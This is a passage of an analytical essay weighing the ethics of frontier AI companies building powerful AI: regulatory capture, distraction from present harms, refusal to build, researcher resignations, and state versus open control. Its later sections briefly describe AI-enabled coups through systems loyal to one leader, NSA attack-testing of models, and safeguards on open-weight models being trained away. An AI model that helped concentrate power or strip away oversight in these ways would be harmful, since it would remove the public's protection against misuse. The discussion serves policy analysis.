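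Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the leaders can get much of this benefit without a law. He explains why in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), another version of the Associated Press report. By looking like the safest bet, the big companies attract the investors, chipmakers and cloud providers that smaller competitors also need, and so build "a wall or a moat" with safety as the reason.

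Karpf says that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only the kind that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that outside evaluators working inside a company would stay independent of it. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, hold companies liable for harm their products cause.

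A sincere reformer would also ask everyone to adopt the practices he had already adopted, which is the purpose of Amodei's race to the top. So a rule that suits Anthropic doesn't show whether Amodei is protecting the public or his market share. Rules that would cost the leading companies more than their smaller rivals are more informative.

California's SB 1047 was such a rule. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes it as a bill to create an oversight board, require safety testing and make the big companies legally liable. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, even though OpenAI's chief executive had asked for regulation. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it guarded support, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The opposition is some evidence against the theory that these companies want safety rules as a barrier against competitors.

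O'Sullivan's account of American policy also fits the capture theory poorly. He objects that a 2023 executive order put its strongest obligations on the largest models, defined by a computation threshold. Such a threshold spares small companies and burdens the leading ones, although it could still discourage a newcomer such as Safe Superintelligence that hopes to reach the frontier.

The critics don't agree about what the industry wants. The AI Now Institute argues that the industry has presented regulation as opposed to innovation and so won a worldwide turn toward deregulation, while Karpf and Rolfes think its leaders would welcome the right rules. Both can be true, because a company may fight liability and welcome a test that it expects to pass. In September 2026 there was little American regulation to capture. President Trump was calling the warnings a hoax that served China's interests,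 while Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had wanted regulation for years. But the companies have already drafted rules that Congress could consider if it does act.

### Attention to present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that armies already use AI systems to kill people while the public conversation returns to existential risk. O'Sullivan points to warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs, and to moderators, mainly in poorer countries, who look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He also cites the air pollution from Musk's AI company in a largely Black neighbourhood of Memphis. These harms don't require superintelligence, and governments could deal with them now. He claims that discussing extinction makes dealing with them seem hardly worth the trouble.

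Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make individual readers less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated the risks of AI.

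Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It had no consistent effect on how they saw present harms, which they rated as more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read. The second experiment suggested that reading about extinction might distract people from present harms, because those who had done so rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the effect didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

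So the simplest form of the charge is probably wrong. But the participants were members of the public who had just read a few headlines, and O'Sullivan is mainly worried about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' time.

The evidence about governments rests mostly on the order of events. Kayser-Bril says the European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk never mentioned societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. That order is suggestive, but she could have had other reasons for doing so, such as pressure from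 member states with AI companies of their own. O'Sullivan acknowledges that the Act tries to regulate present harms as well as future ones.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds most of the causal steps doubtful. One step is that talk of extinction increased the hype and investment around AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the rapid development that followed caused the fear.

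The charge is stronger against academic work. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and hardly any discussion of big technology companies' power. That omission matters in a literature about who or what might take control. But their sample ends in September 2024 and excludes the books, blogs and unreviewed papers that, as they note, dominate the debate.

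The line between present and future harm is also less clear than it was in 2023. The Associated Press lists "uncontrolled hacking incidents" among the issues that talk of extinction distracts people from. One of those incidents was the break-in at Hugging Face, which Amodei cites as a warning about losing control of AI.

### A choice that looks like fate

O'Sullivan calls the remaining charge "the manufacture of inevitability". In this account, executives say that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. Investors then fund the companies because AGI seems near, researchers join them because the future seems to be there, and governments avoid regulating them so as not to handicap their national champions. The money and talent bring AGI sooner, which makes the prediction look wise. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan thinks they mean "you can't stop us". Ball similarly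 objects to treating technical advance as almost a law of nature.

This is the most damaging of the four charges because it attacks the premise that someone will build the technology soon, while the others mostly leave the premises alone. It also doesn't require bad faith. Each company can correctly observe that its rivals will continue if it stops, but its rivals are observing the same thing about it. OpenAI won't give way because of its rivals, and it is a large part of the reason Anthropic and Google won't either. No single company controls whether the technology is built soon, but the companies could decide that together. The builders' switch in September 2026, from calling a slowdown untenable to calling for one, shows that they know this.

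O'Sullivan's account doesn't prove that anyone could have prevented the technology. A prediction that attracts money may still be true, and a field with several well-funded competitors in two rival countries is hard to stop even if everyone in it admits to having a choice. Historians would have to determine how close each company's rivals really were.

### Judging one's own virtue

Even a builder with no interest in money could easily be wrong to think "we are more careful than they are", because people are poor judges of how virtuous they are compared with others.

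In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning found that Cornell University students predicted other students' generosity much more accurately than their own. Before a charity drive, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil, and on average they expected 56% of other students to buy one. In the end, 43% did. In another experiment, students predicted that they would give away $2.44 of a $5 payment and that others would give $1.83. Students who faced the real decision gave $1.53.

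Tappin and McKay (2017), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on traits of morality, sociability and competence. Some difference is reasonable, since people know more about themselves than about strangers. Tappin and McKay estimated how much of the difference this could justify and treated the rest as irrational. Nearly everyone overrated their own morality, and by more than they overrated their sociability or competence.

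The general effect has held up. Ziano, Mok and Feldman (2021) repeated a 1985 study with more than 1,500 Americans and again found that participants rated desirable traits as more descriptive of themselves than of others. Zell and colleagues (2020) pooled studies with over 950,000 participants and found a large tendency for people to rate themselves above average. Neither paper retested the daffodil figures.

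*Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (2019) complicates this by finding that feeling morally superior can make people behave better, at least where it shows. In one experiment, about 326 people received fake test results telling half of them that they were morally superior to others and the rest that they were about equal. They then had to decide who would do the longer of two tasks. Among people for whom being moral mattered most, the flattering result roughly tripled the odds of taking the longer task or letting chance decide. The researchers' interpretation, given in the title, is that moral superiority is "about better appearances". If that is right, leaders' good opinion of themselves would improve their company's published commitments the most, and its private decisions are a better test of them.

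The participants in these studies were students and volunteers, not executives, and they made small choices, usually once and with little to lose. Executives might learn to see themselves more clearly, because they make the same kind of decision many times and have lawyers, boards and reporters to correct them. But they also have far more reason to think well of themselves, and they choose many of their advisers. No experiment has settled which of these effects is larger.

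Selection is a further reason to expect overconfidence among founders. People who suspected that they would be no more careful than OpenAI had no reason to start a safer alternative to it, so those who did start one mostly have a high opinion of their own care. Some of them may be right. These findings are about averages and can't show that Amodei or Sutskever is mistaken. But Epley and Dunning's students predicted other people's behavior better than their own, which suggests forecasting what a company will do from how companies under similar pressure have behaved, and giving less weight to what its founders expect of themselves.

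### Sincere, worried and still in charge

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the critics' charges of advertising, distraction and regulatory capture all "clearly false". He argues that such plots would be very stupid, that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the leaders were worried before they had companies.

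To show what outside experts think, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or some similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for inventing deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and who both began warning about it in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

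Other witnesses gave up or risked money to speak, which makes their testimony much better evidence than that of people who stand to gain by it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic.

Some of this evidence is weaker than Alexander suggests. The survey figures are guesses about something that has never happened, and they vary with the question asked. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median researcher gave 5%. Even AI researchers who own no shares have some interest in the importance of their field. Alexander also writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton had just resigned from Google. Still, the fear is clearly common among people who gain nothing from Anthropic's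 share price. That doesn't make the fear correct, but it means people don't have to rely on executives' word for it.

Amodei is Alexander's best example from the leaders' pasts. In October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, and a 62-page record of the discussion survives. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Altman and Musk had also voiced their fears before OpenAI existed.

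This is enough to reject the idea that the leaders invented the danger to sell AI, since people don't usually begin a marketing campaign years before they have a product. But an early belief can still change later. Amodei's account of the danger in 2017 is close to the one he gives now, but his remedy changed. He first wanted the laboratories to cooperate, then founded another one after losing the argument inside OpenAI, and only in 2026 went back to asking them all to slow down together. The incentives reward founding the company, and his sincerity about the danger is no evidence that founding it was the right response.

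Alexander doesn't list the charge about inevitability among the plots he rejects, and his evidence has little bearing on it. The people he cites also help the builders less than one might expect. Hinton, Bengio, Kokotajlo and Coxon agree with Amodei that AI could be catastrophic, which supports the first premise of the careful-builder argument. But Kokotajlo and Coxon worked at the companies that make the rest of the argument, and they left. Karpf can accept everything Alexander says about motives, because he had already granted that Amodei means well. He objects to a company shaping the rules that bind it, whether or not Amodei is honest.

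## The case for refusing to build

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a young chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research along faster. The colleague is making the offer partly because this other man's zeal alarms him.

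This is the careful-builder argument applied to one employee. The weapons are coming anyway, the other candidate is worse, and George can reduce the harm by taking the job. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, should tell him to take it, because his family gets an income and the research goes more slowly. George will hate the work, and they should count that too, but it is a small harm compared with a faster weapons programme.

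Williams accepted the arithmetic but objected that consequentialism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Another man's zeal then becomes a reason for George to spend his working life on something he thinks is wrong. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. If George has to set aside his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans change the calculation, he is no longer acting from them. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning his wholeness, the fit between what he believes and what he does.

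Williams accepted that consequences can sometimes decide what a person should do. In a companion example, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and Williams thought that Jim probably should. People who believe that AI could kill everyone may feel that the stakes put them closer to Jim than to George. AI researchers do face far larger stakes than Jim, but their evidence is more like George's. Jim can see the soldiers and the villagers, while George has only his recruiter's word.

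### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, used this excuse as the title of a 1975 paper. He found two claims in it. One is that my contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that if I don't do it, someone else will.

Glover rejected the claim about small contributions with a thought experiment. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one person's lunch and plainly leaves that person hungry. So on the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit can say that he has harmed no one, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole.

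The same reasoning applies to a large company. Suppose a company with a thousand researchers adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. Each researcher's equal share is one chance in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 80,000 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die). If the company instead lowers the risk by one point, each researcher gets credit for saving 80,000 expected lives.

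Glover took the claim about replacement more seriously. If somebody else would do the same work, refusing doesn't change the outcome, and a consequentialist can object to taking the job only because of its side effects. For example, taking it may make the next compromise easier, while refusing may encourage others to refuse. Glover suspected that people who refuse just to keep their hands clean care too much about their own virtue. Williams replied in 1976 that someone like George can refuse out of concern for what the weapons do to people, without thinking about himself at all.

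So the excuse can be good, but only if its factual premise is true. Williams stipulated that it was true in George's case. In real cases, somebody has to find out who would get the job and what they would do with it. The few scientists who refused weapons work faced the same questions.

### Nobody asked the passengers

Even a builder who is right that someone else would build the technology instead may not be entitled to take the risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the leading AI companies to a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver does ask the passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, had asked almost none of the eight billion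 people he might be putting at risk.

The release of GPT-5 did not cause a catastrophe. That is weak evidence that releasing it was safe, since an action with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe usually won't cause one.

The comparison allows for some risk. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, notes that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks should weigh heavily. He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. His own is 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his,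 but says it is far below the present risk, which he estimates to be in the double-digit percentages.

He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly less than half. The total risk would grow more slowly if the risks were not independent, which is possible because a single fact, such as how hard alignment turns out to be, could determine the outcome of many releases. Even then, a limit on each release would not cap the total risk.

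Häggström doesn't think medical consent can apply to this case. A patient can refuse an operation, but if every person on Earth could veto a large engineering project, nobody could carry one out. Solar geoengineering raises the same difficulty. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw nothing like this.

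A careful builder can answer that nobody consented to the rivals' gamble either, and that joining the race reduces the risk. This is like the taxi driver saying that a drunk will take the wheel if he gets out. The passengers might want him to stay, or they might want to take the keys away from both men, and he can't know which without asking. The consent objection therefore doesn't rule out a careful company building, but the company can't treat its own favourable estimate of the risk as permission.

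One of the best statements of this case comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write Claude's constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), an essay giving his reasons for the move, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and writes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He doesn't think that medical and economic benefits justify it at the present level of understanding. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it anyway, which is the claim that Glover took seriously.

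### What the refusers ask for

The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the refusal view in its simplest form. The people who have acted on a similar view ask for more complicated things.

Jacob Coxon spent three years pretraining AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned on 8 September 2026. In a statement reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he says that many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves". He calls this a "hubristic gamble" and says that rushing to solve alignment would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. His argument puts the burden of proof on the builder, who has to show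 that the alternatives to racing have failed.

Coxon left the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In his statement, he asks other researchers to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work because "it's happening anyway", but he doesn't tell them to quit. He hopes the American companies will reach agreements with each other, and he thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

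He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners eventually. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his account is more reliable on the company's mood than on its record.

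A month later, Yoshua Bengio asked more of researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which he addressed to those he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admits that for years he told himself the dangers were remote, because he needed to believe it to continue the work he loved. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects both "better our company" and "better our democracy" because he thinks no company and neither country is ready to build AI safely.

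Bengio is also recruiting. He wants these researchers to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. Like OpenAI and Anthropic before it, LawZero was founded as a safer alternative to existing builders that its founder considers too reckless. Unlike both companies today, it has no shareholders, though OpenAI also began as a nonprofit.

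The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, goes furthest. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. If they are right, a careful builder gains nothing by building it first. The institute therefore wants an international ban, enforced by treaty. This argument fully answers the careful builder only for readers who share the institute's near-certainty. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a builder's care might still make a large difference.

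The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, supports a conditional pause in AI research and development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the pause should start as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

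Someone can also want the companies to stop without believing in superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. He still wants companies to stop developing agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks this would cost them almost nothing. That may be true of the hacking tools, but long unsupervised runs are a large part of what the companies now sell.

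### Would somebody worse take the job?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, gives the fullest defence of staying. He acknowledges that he is married to the company's president and has a large financial stake in it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he expected only a slight slowdown if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, because plenty of people who want to win would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown in itself, but thought that losing worried staff would make the overall result worse.

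Whether that is right depends largely on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable. If he leaves, Anthropic hires the next-best candidate, who, judging by the salaries these companies pay, is probably noticeably worse or hard to find. It is also unclear how much a person in such a job can act on their scruples, other than by working slowly. A safety researcher has far more room to do so. Somebody who really wants to know whether a model is deceiving its developers will look harder than somebody who just wants the model approved.

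The replacement argument is therefore weak for people who make AI more powerful and much better for people who try to make it safe. Bengio addresses his call to safety-minded staff, whose departure would do the most harm if their work lowers the risk. To answer this objection, he has to argue that some of their work mainly helps companies ship the next model. Carlsmith, however, thinks somebody must learn how to make frontier systems safe, since most proposals for a pause would give people time to do just that.

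Safety staff can also leave a developer and keep working on safety. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the risks from AI companies' systems. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped between making way for less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. Benton doubts that governments will restrain AI while outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier, and he moved to help them see it. Carlsmith himself worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, in which case the next one would be more valuable elsewhere.

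### Pressing for change from inside

People who stay can hope to influence what their company does. Carlsmith says a frontier company is well placed, for example, to publish alignment research on the strongest models, demonstrate frightening behaviour, support regulation and raise the alarm at the right moment. But he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do any of these things if that would significantly hurt its commercial success. Karnofsky's hopes also rest mostly on measures cheap enough for other companies to copy. If they are right, insiders can win many cheap improvements but may lose the most important argument, over whether to stop.

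Karnofsky supports his view with the example of campaigns for farm animals. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy persuaded many food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, sometimes after a handful of protesters turned up, and he estimates that half or more of the promises have been kept. This is a good example of companies changing their conduct without a law, although the protesters didn't work for the companies they changed.

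Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If so, the leaders have little need for junior colleagues to warn them. Amodei tried to change OpenAI from a senior position, then gave up and founded a competitor. Employees have more power when they act together, as OpenAI's staff showed when they forced Altman's return in 2023, but they can threaten to quit only while they still work there.

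Staying also puts pressure on a person's judgement. Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except when writing about his own work there, but he also accepted shares. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader objected that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by judging it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but said he also cared about what the money could do for charity and for his own life and family. He said he would take the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

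Evan Hubinger stayed too. The day after Coxon resigned, he published a post in which he agreed with Coxon about what people at Anthropic believe and estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says that Hubinger is sincere and has worked on the problem for almost ten years, since long before language models were lucrative. The only reason Hubinger gives in the post for staying is that he believes Anthropic is trying its best, and he admits alongside it that there is no plan yet for superintelligence. The Next Web infers that he accepts the reasoning Coxon rejected.

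Trying hard isn't enough to justify staying if nobody knows how to succeed. Carlsmith gives a better defence of staying, and names Hubinger as one of the people it fits. He says employees should expect, as a first guess, to strengthen whatever their employer is doing, good or bad, but one person's work can do good even inside a harmful institution. Alignment research at a frontier company could well be work of that kind. Hubinger can't decide whether to stay based on a 10% risk alone, because he needs to know how much the risk would change if he left, and neither he nor Coxon has estimated that.

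The two of them also had more effect together than either would have had alone. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Coxon's announcement had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024. The post attributes the difference to the current staff who confirmed what Coxon said. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he kept building. He proposed pacing development, not the ban on capability improvements that Coxon had suggested.

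### If one company stopped

Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals' reaction would be "This is awesome!" because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit people who want to be at the frontier. He rejects the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In such a dilemma, a company might stop because it expects others who reason the same way to stop too. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both answer that some competitors don't want to stop and would keep racing regardless, so Anthropic's choice is little evidence of what they would do.

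This argument was more convincing in July 2025 than it is now. Since then, Altman and Musk have publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down. They may not mean it, but it is now harder to claim that their companies, Anthropic's main rivals, don't want to slow down.

Karnofsky says he would stop, even if others did not, if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve and whether the world would take the announcement seriously. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out on its own and focus on advocacy and published alignment research. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

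The objection to halting alone is a good one, but it does not apply to most of the people in this dispute. Coxon wants the companies to slow down together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants everyone to stop, and the AI Futures Project wants a pause that leads to talks with China. For them the hard question is whether they can get the others to join.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an American pause wouldn't be enough without a deal with China. If the talks failed, his fallback of going as slowly as possible without losing would look a lot like the pacing that Amodei already supports. They disagree about whether to try a pause first. Trying and failing would use up part of the lead, and somebody would have to decide when the talks had failed while the companies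 pressed to restart. But a builder who says that stopping is impossible is predicting that those talks would fail, and no company can hold them on its own.

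## The case for giving control to governments or to everyone

Only governments can hold talks like these, and some people think governments should also control the technology. Others want to give control to everyone. People in either camp can accept that AI is coming, and even that a careful company should build it, and still object to a few private companies deciding what happens next.

### An elected government in charge

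Supporters of government control argue that decisions that put everyone at risk belong to an institution that answers to the public. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but nobody elected Altman or Amodei. The argument is weaker across borders, because the American government answers only to Americans.

Security is another argument for government control. If a model is as dangerous as a weapon, whoever holds it has to keep foreign spies away from it, and states have more practice at this than companies. VandeHei (2026) points out in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies currently secure and police themselves. VandeHei thinks the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and eavesdrops for the United States, is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models by attacking them.

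The United States chose government control of nuclear weapons in 1946, when Congress put the weapons and the material for them under a civilian commission. No American company has ever owned a nuclear weapon. But state ownership did not stop the arms race with the Soviet Union, and by the late 1960s the US government had more than 30,000 of the weapons.

The main objection is that a state with a monopoly on powerful AI could turn it on its own people. Amodei's point that AI could replace officers who might refuse orders applies to any state. Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, argues that rulers could also stop needing officials and taxpayers, since software could do the officials' work and income from data centres could replace taxes on wages. People might still vote, but a government that no longer needed their cooperation would have less reason to bargain with them. Ball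 works for OpenAI, which would lose from a state takeover, though he says no company should have such power either.

A coup could bring about the same result suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that plotters have needed many people's help. Plotters would not need that help if they had AI systems loyal to one leader, or far stronger AI than anyone else could use. The head of a company could try this too, but a head of state already has an army. One remedy is to divide command of the systems among several institutions. State control could therefore be fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on how many officials have to agree.

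It also matters whether the public can see what the state is doing. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it. This oversight may well have made people safer, but voters can't judge officials on decisions they never hear about, so secret control loses much of the democratic authority that was supposed to justify it.

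### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought in court over who sets limits on the military's use of Anthropic's AI. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such designations let the military exclude suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage or spy on its systems.

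The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both decisions can be right, since a government may have a real security concern about a company and also punish it for speaking.

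The government has a serious point. If a supplier could decide mid-operation that the military had broken its terms, and then change or withdraw the model, commanders couldn't rely on the model, and elected officials would need a company's permission to defend the country. But OpenAI and Google can influence their models too, so if this ability is enough to make a supplier a risk, every AI company is a risk. Anthropic differed in asking for limits, and other suppliers may conclude that it is safer to avoid asking for them.

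Anthropic's case begins with a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse some kinds of business. A government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere, but a designation goes well beyond that. The two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude are also the first that someone worried by Ball's argument would exclude, because they let a state watch its citizens and use force without many people's cooperation. Amodei had already called domestic mass surveillance illegitimate, so the company was holding, at considerable cost, to a limit its chief executive had stated publicly.

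This doesn't make a company a good guardian of civil liberties in general. A supplier that is free to refuse to help with surveillance is also free to refuse to help with something most voters want. It can drop its conditions when it needs the contract, and if it doesn't, a competitor may sell without them. A law passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and voters could press to change it. Without such a law, citizens would have to trust the officials who want to use the system if the government's position prevailed, or the people who sell it if Anthropic's did.

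The Pentagon could also escape a supplier's influence by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company could alter it or switch it off. Open weights appeal to many other people for the same reason.

### Spreading it widely

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for openness in October 2023. He accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, and wrote on X that if their campaign of fear succeeded, a few companies would control AI. He asked what that would mean for democracy and cultural diversity. If people get most of their information through AI systems, whoever trains those systems has great influence over what people believe, and users in Senegal or Vietnam may want a model they can adapt themselves.

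Mark Zuckerberg added a security argument for open models in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He doubted that developers could keep closed models secret, because foreign spies are good at stealing and a model fits on a small drive. He also expected large institutions to use widely available AI to hold smaller bad actors in check. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

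Jensen Huang of Nvidia has told governments that every country should produce its own AI. In June 2025 he attacked the careful-builder argument, saying that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang argued that people who want to develop AI safely should do it in the open. Advocates of openness have commercial interests, as the builders do. Huang would sell more chips with a hundred builders than with five, and LeCun now runs an AI company.

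In September 2026 Huang called the builders' fears "made up", according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). If he is right, openness has benefits and few risks. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous needs a better reason to spread it. Altman gave one in a 2015 interview, when he and Musk were announcing OpenAI. Asked by the interviewer, Steven Levy, whether giving everyone the technology would empower "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. He thought this far safer than a single AI with nothing to counteract it.

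OpenAI still argues for wide distribution, but it now means giving people access to AI, not necessarily to the weights. In the plan that Altman and Jakub Pachocki published in June 2026, OpenAI compared AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s, and argued that the safer future is one where power is "broadly distributed". When a model runs on OpenAI's computers, the company can watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can train away the safeguards.

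So the plan would spread the use of AI widely while leaving OpenAI to decide what to train and what to release. Altman and Pachocki do want others to have a say, through public oversight and an international organization that could slow development. They also want society to build "resilience", as it did for cars with seat belts, crash tests and driving licences, although cars were on the road for decades before seat belts became standard.

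OpenAI has already limited how widely it distributes power. In September 2026 it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of these abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This was probably sensible, but it meant that a private company was choosing whom to trust.

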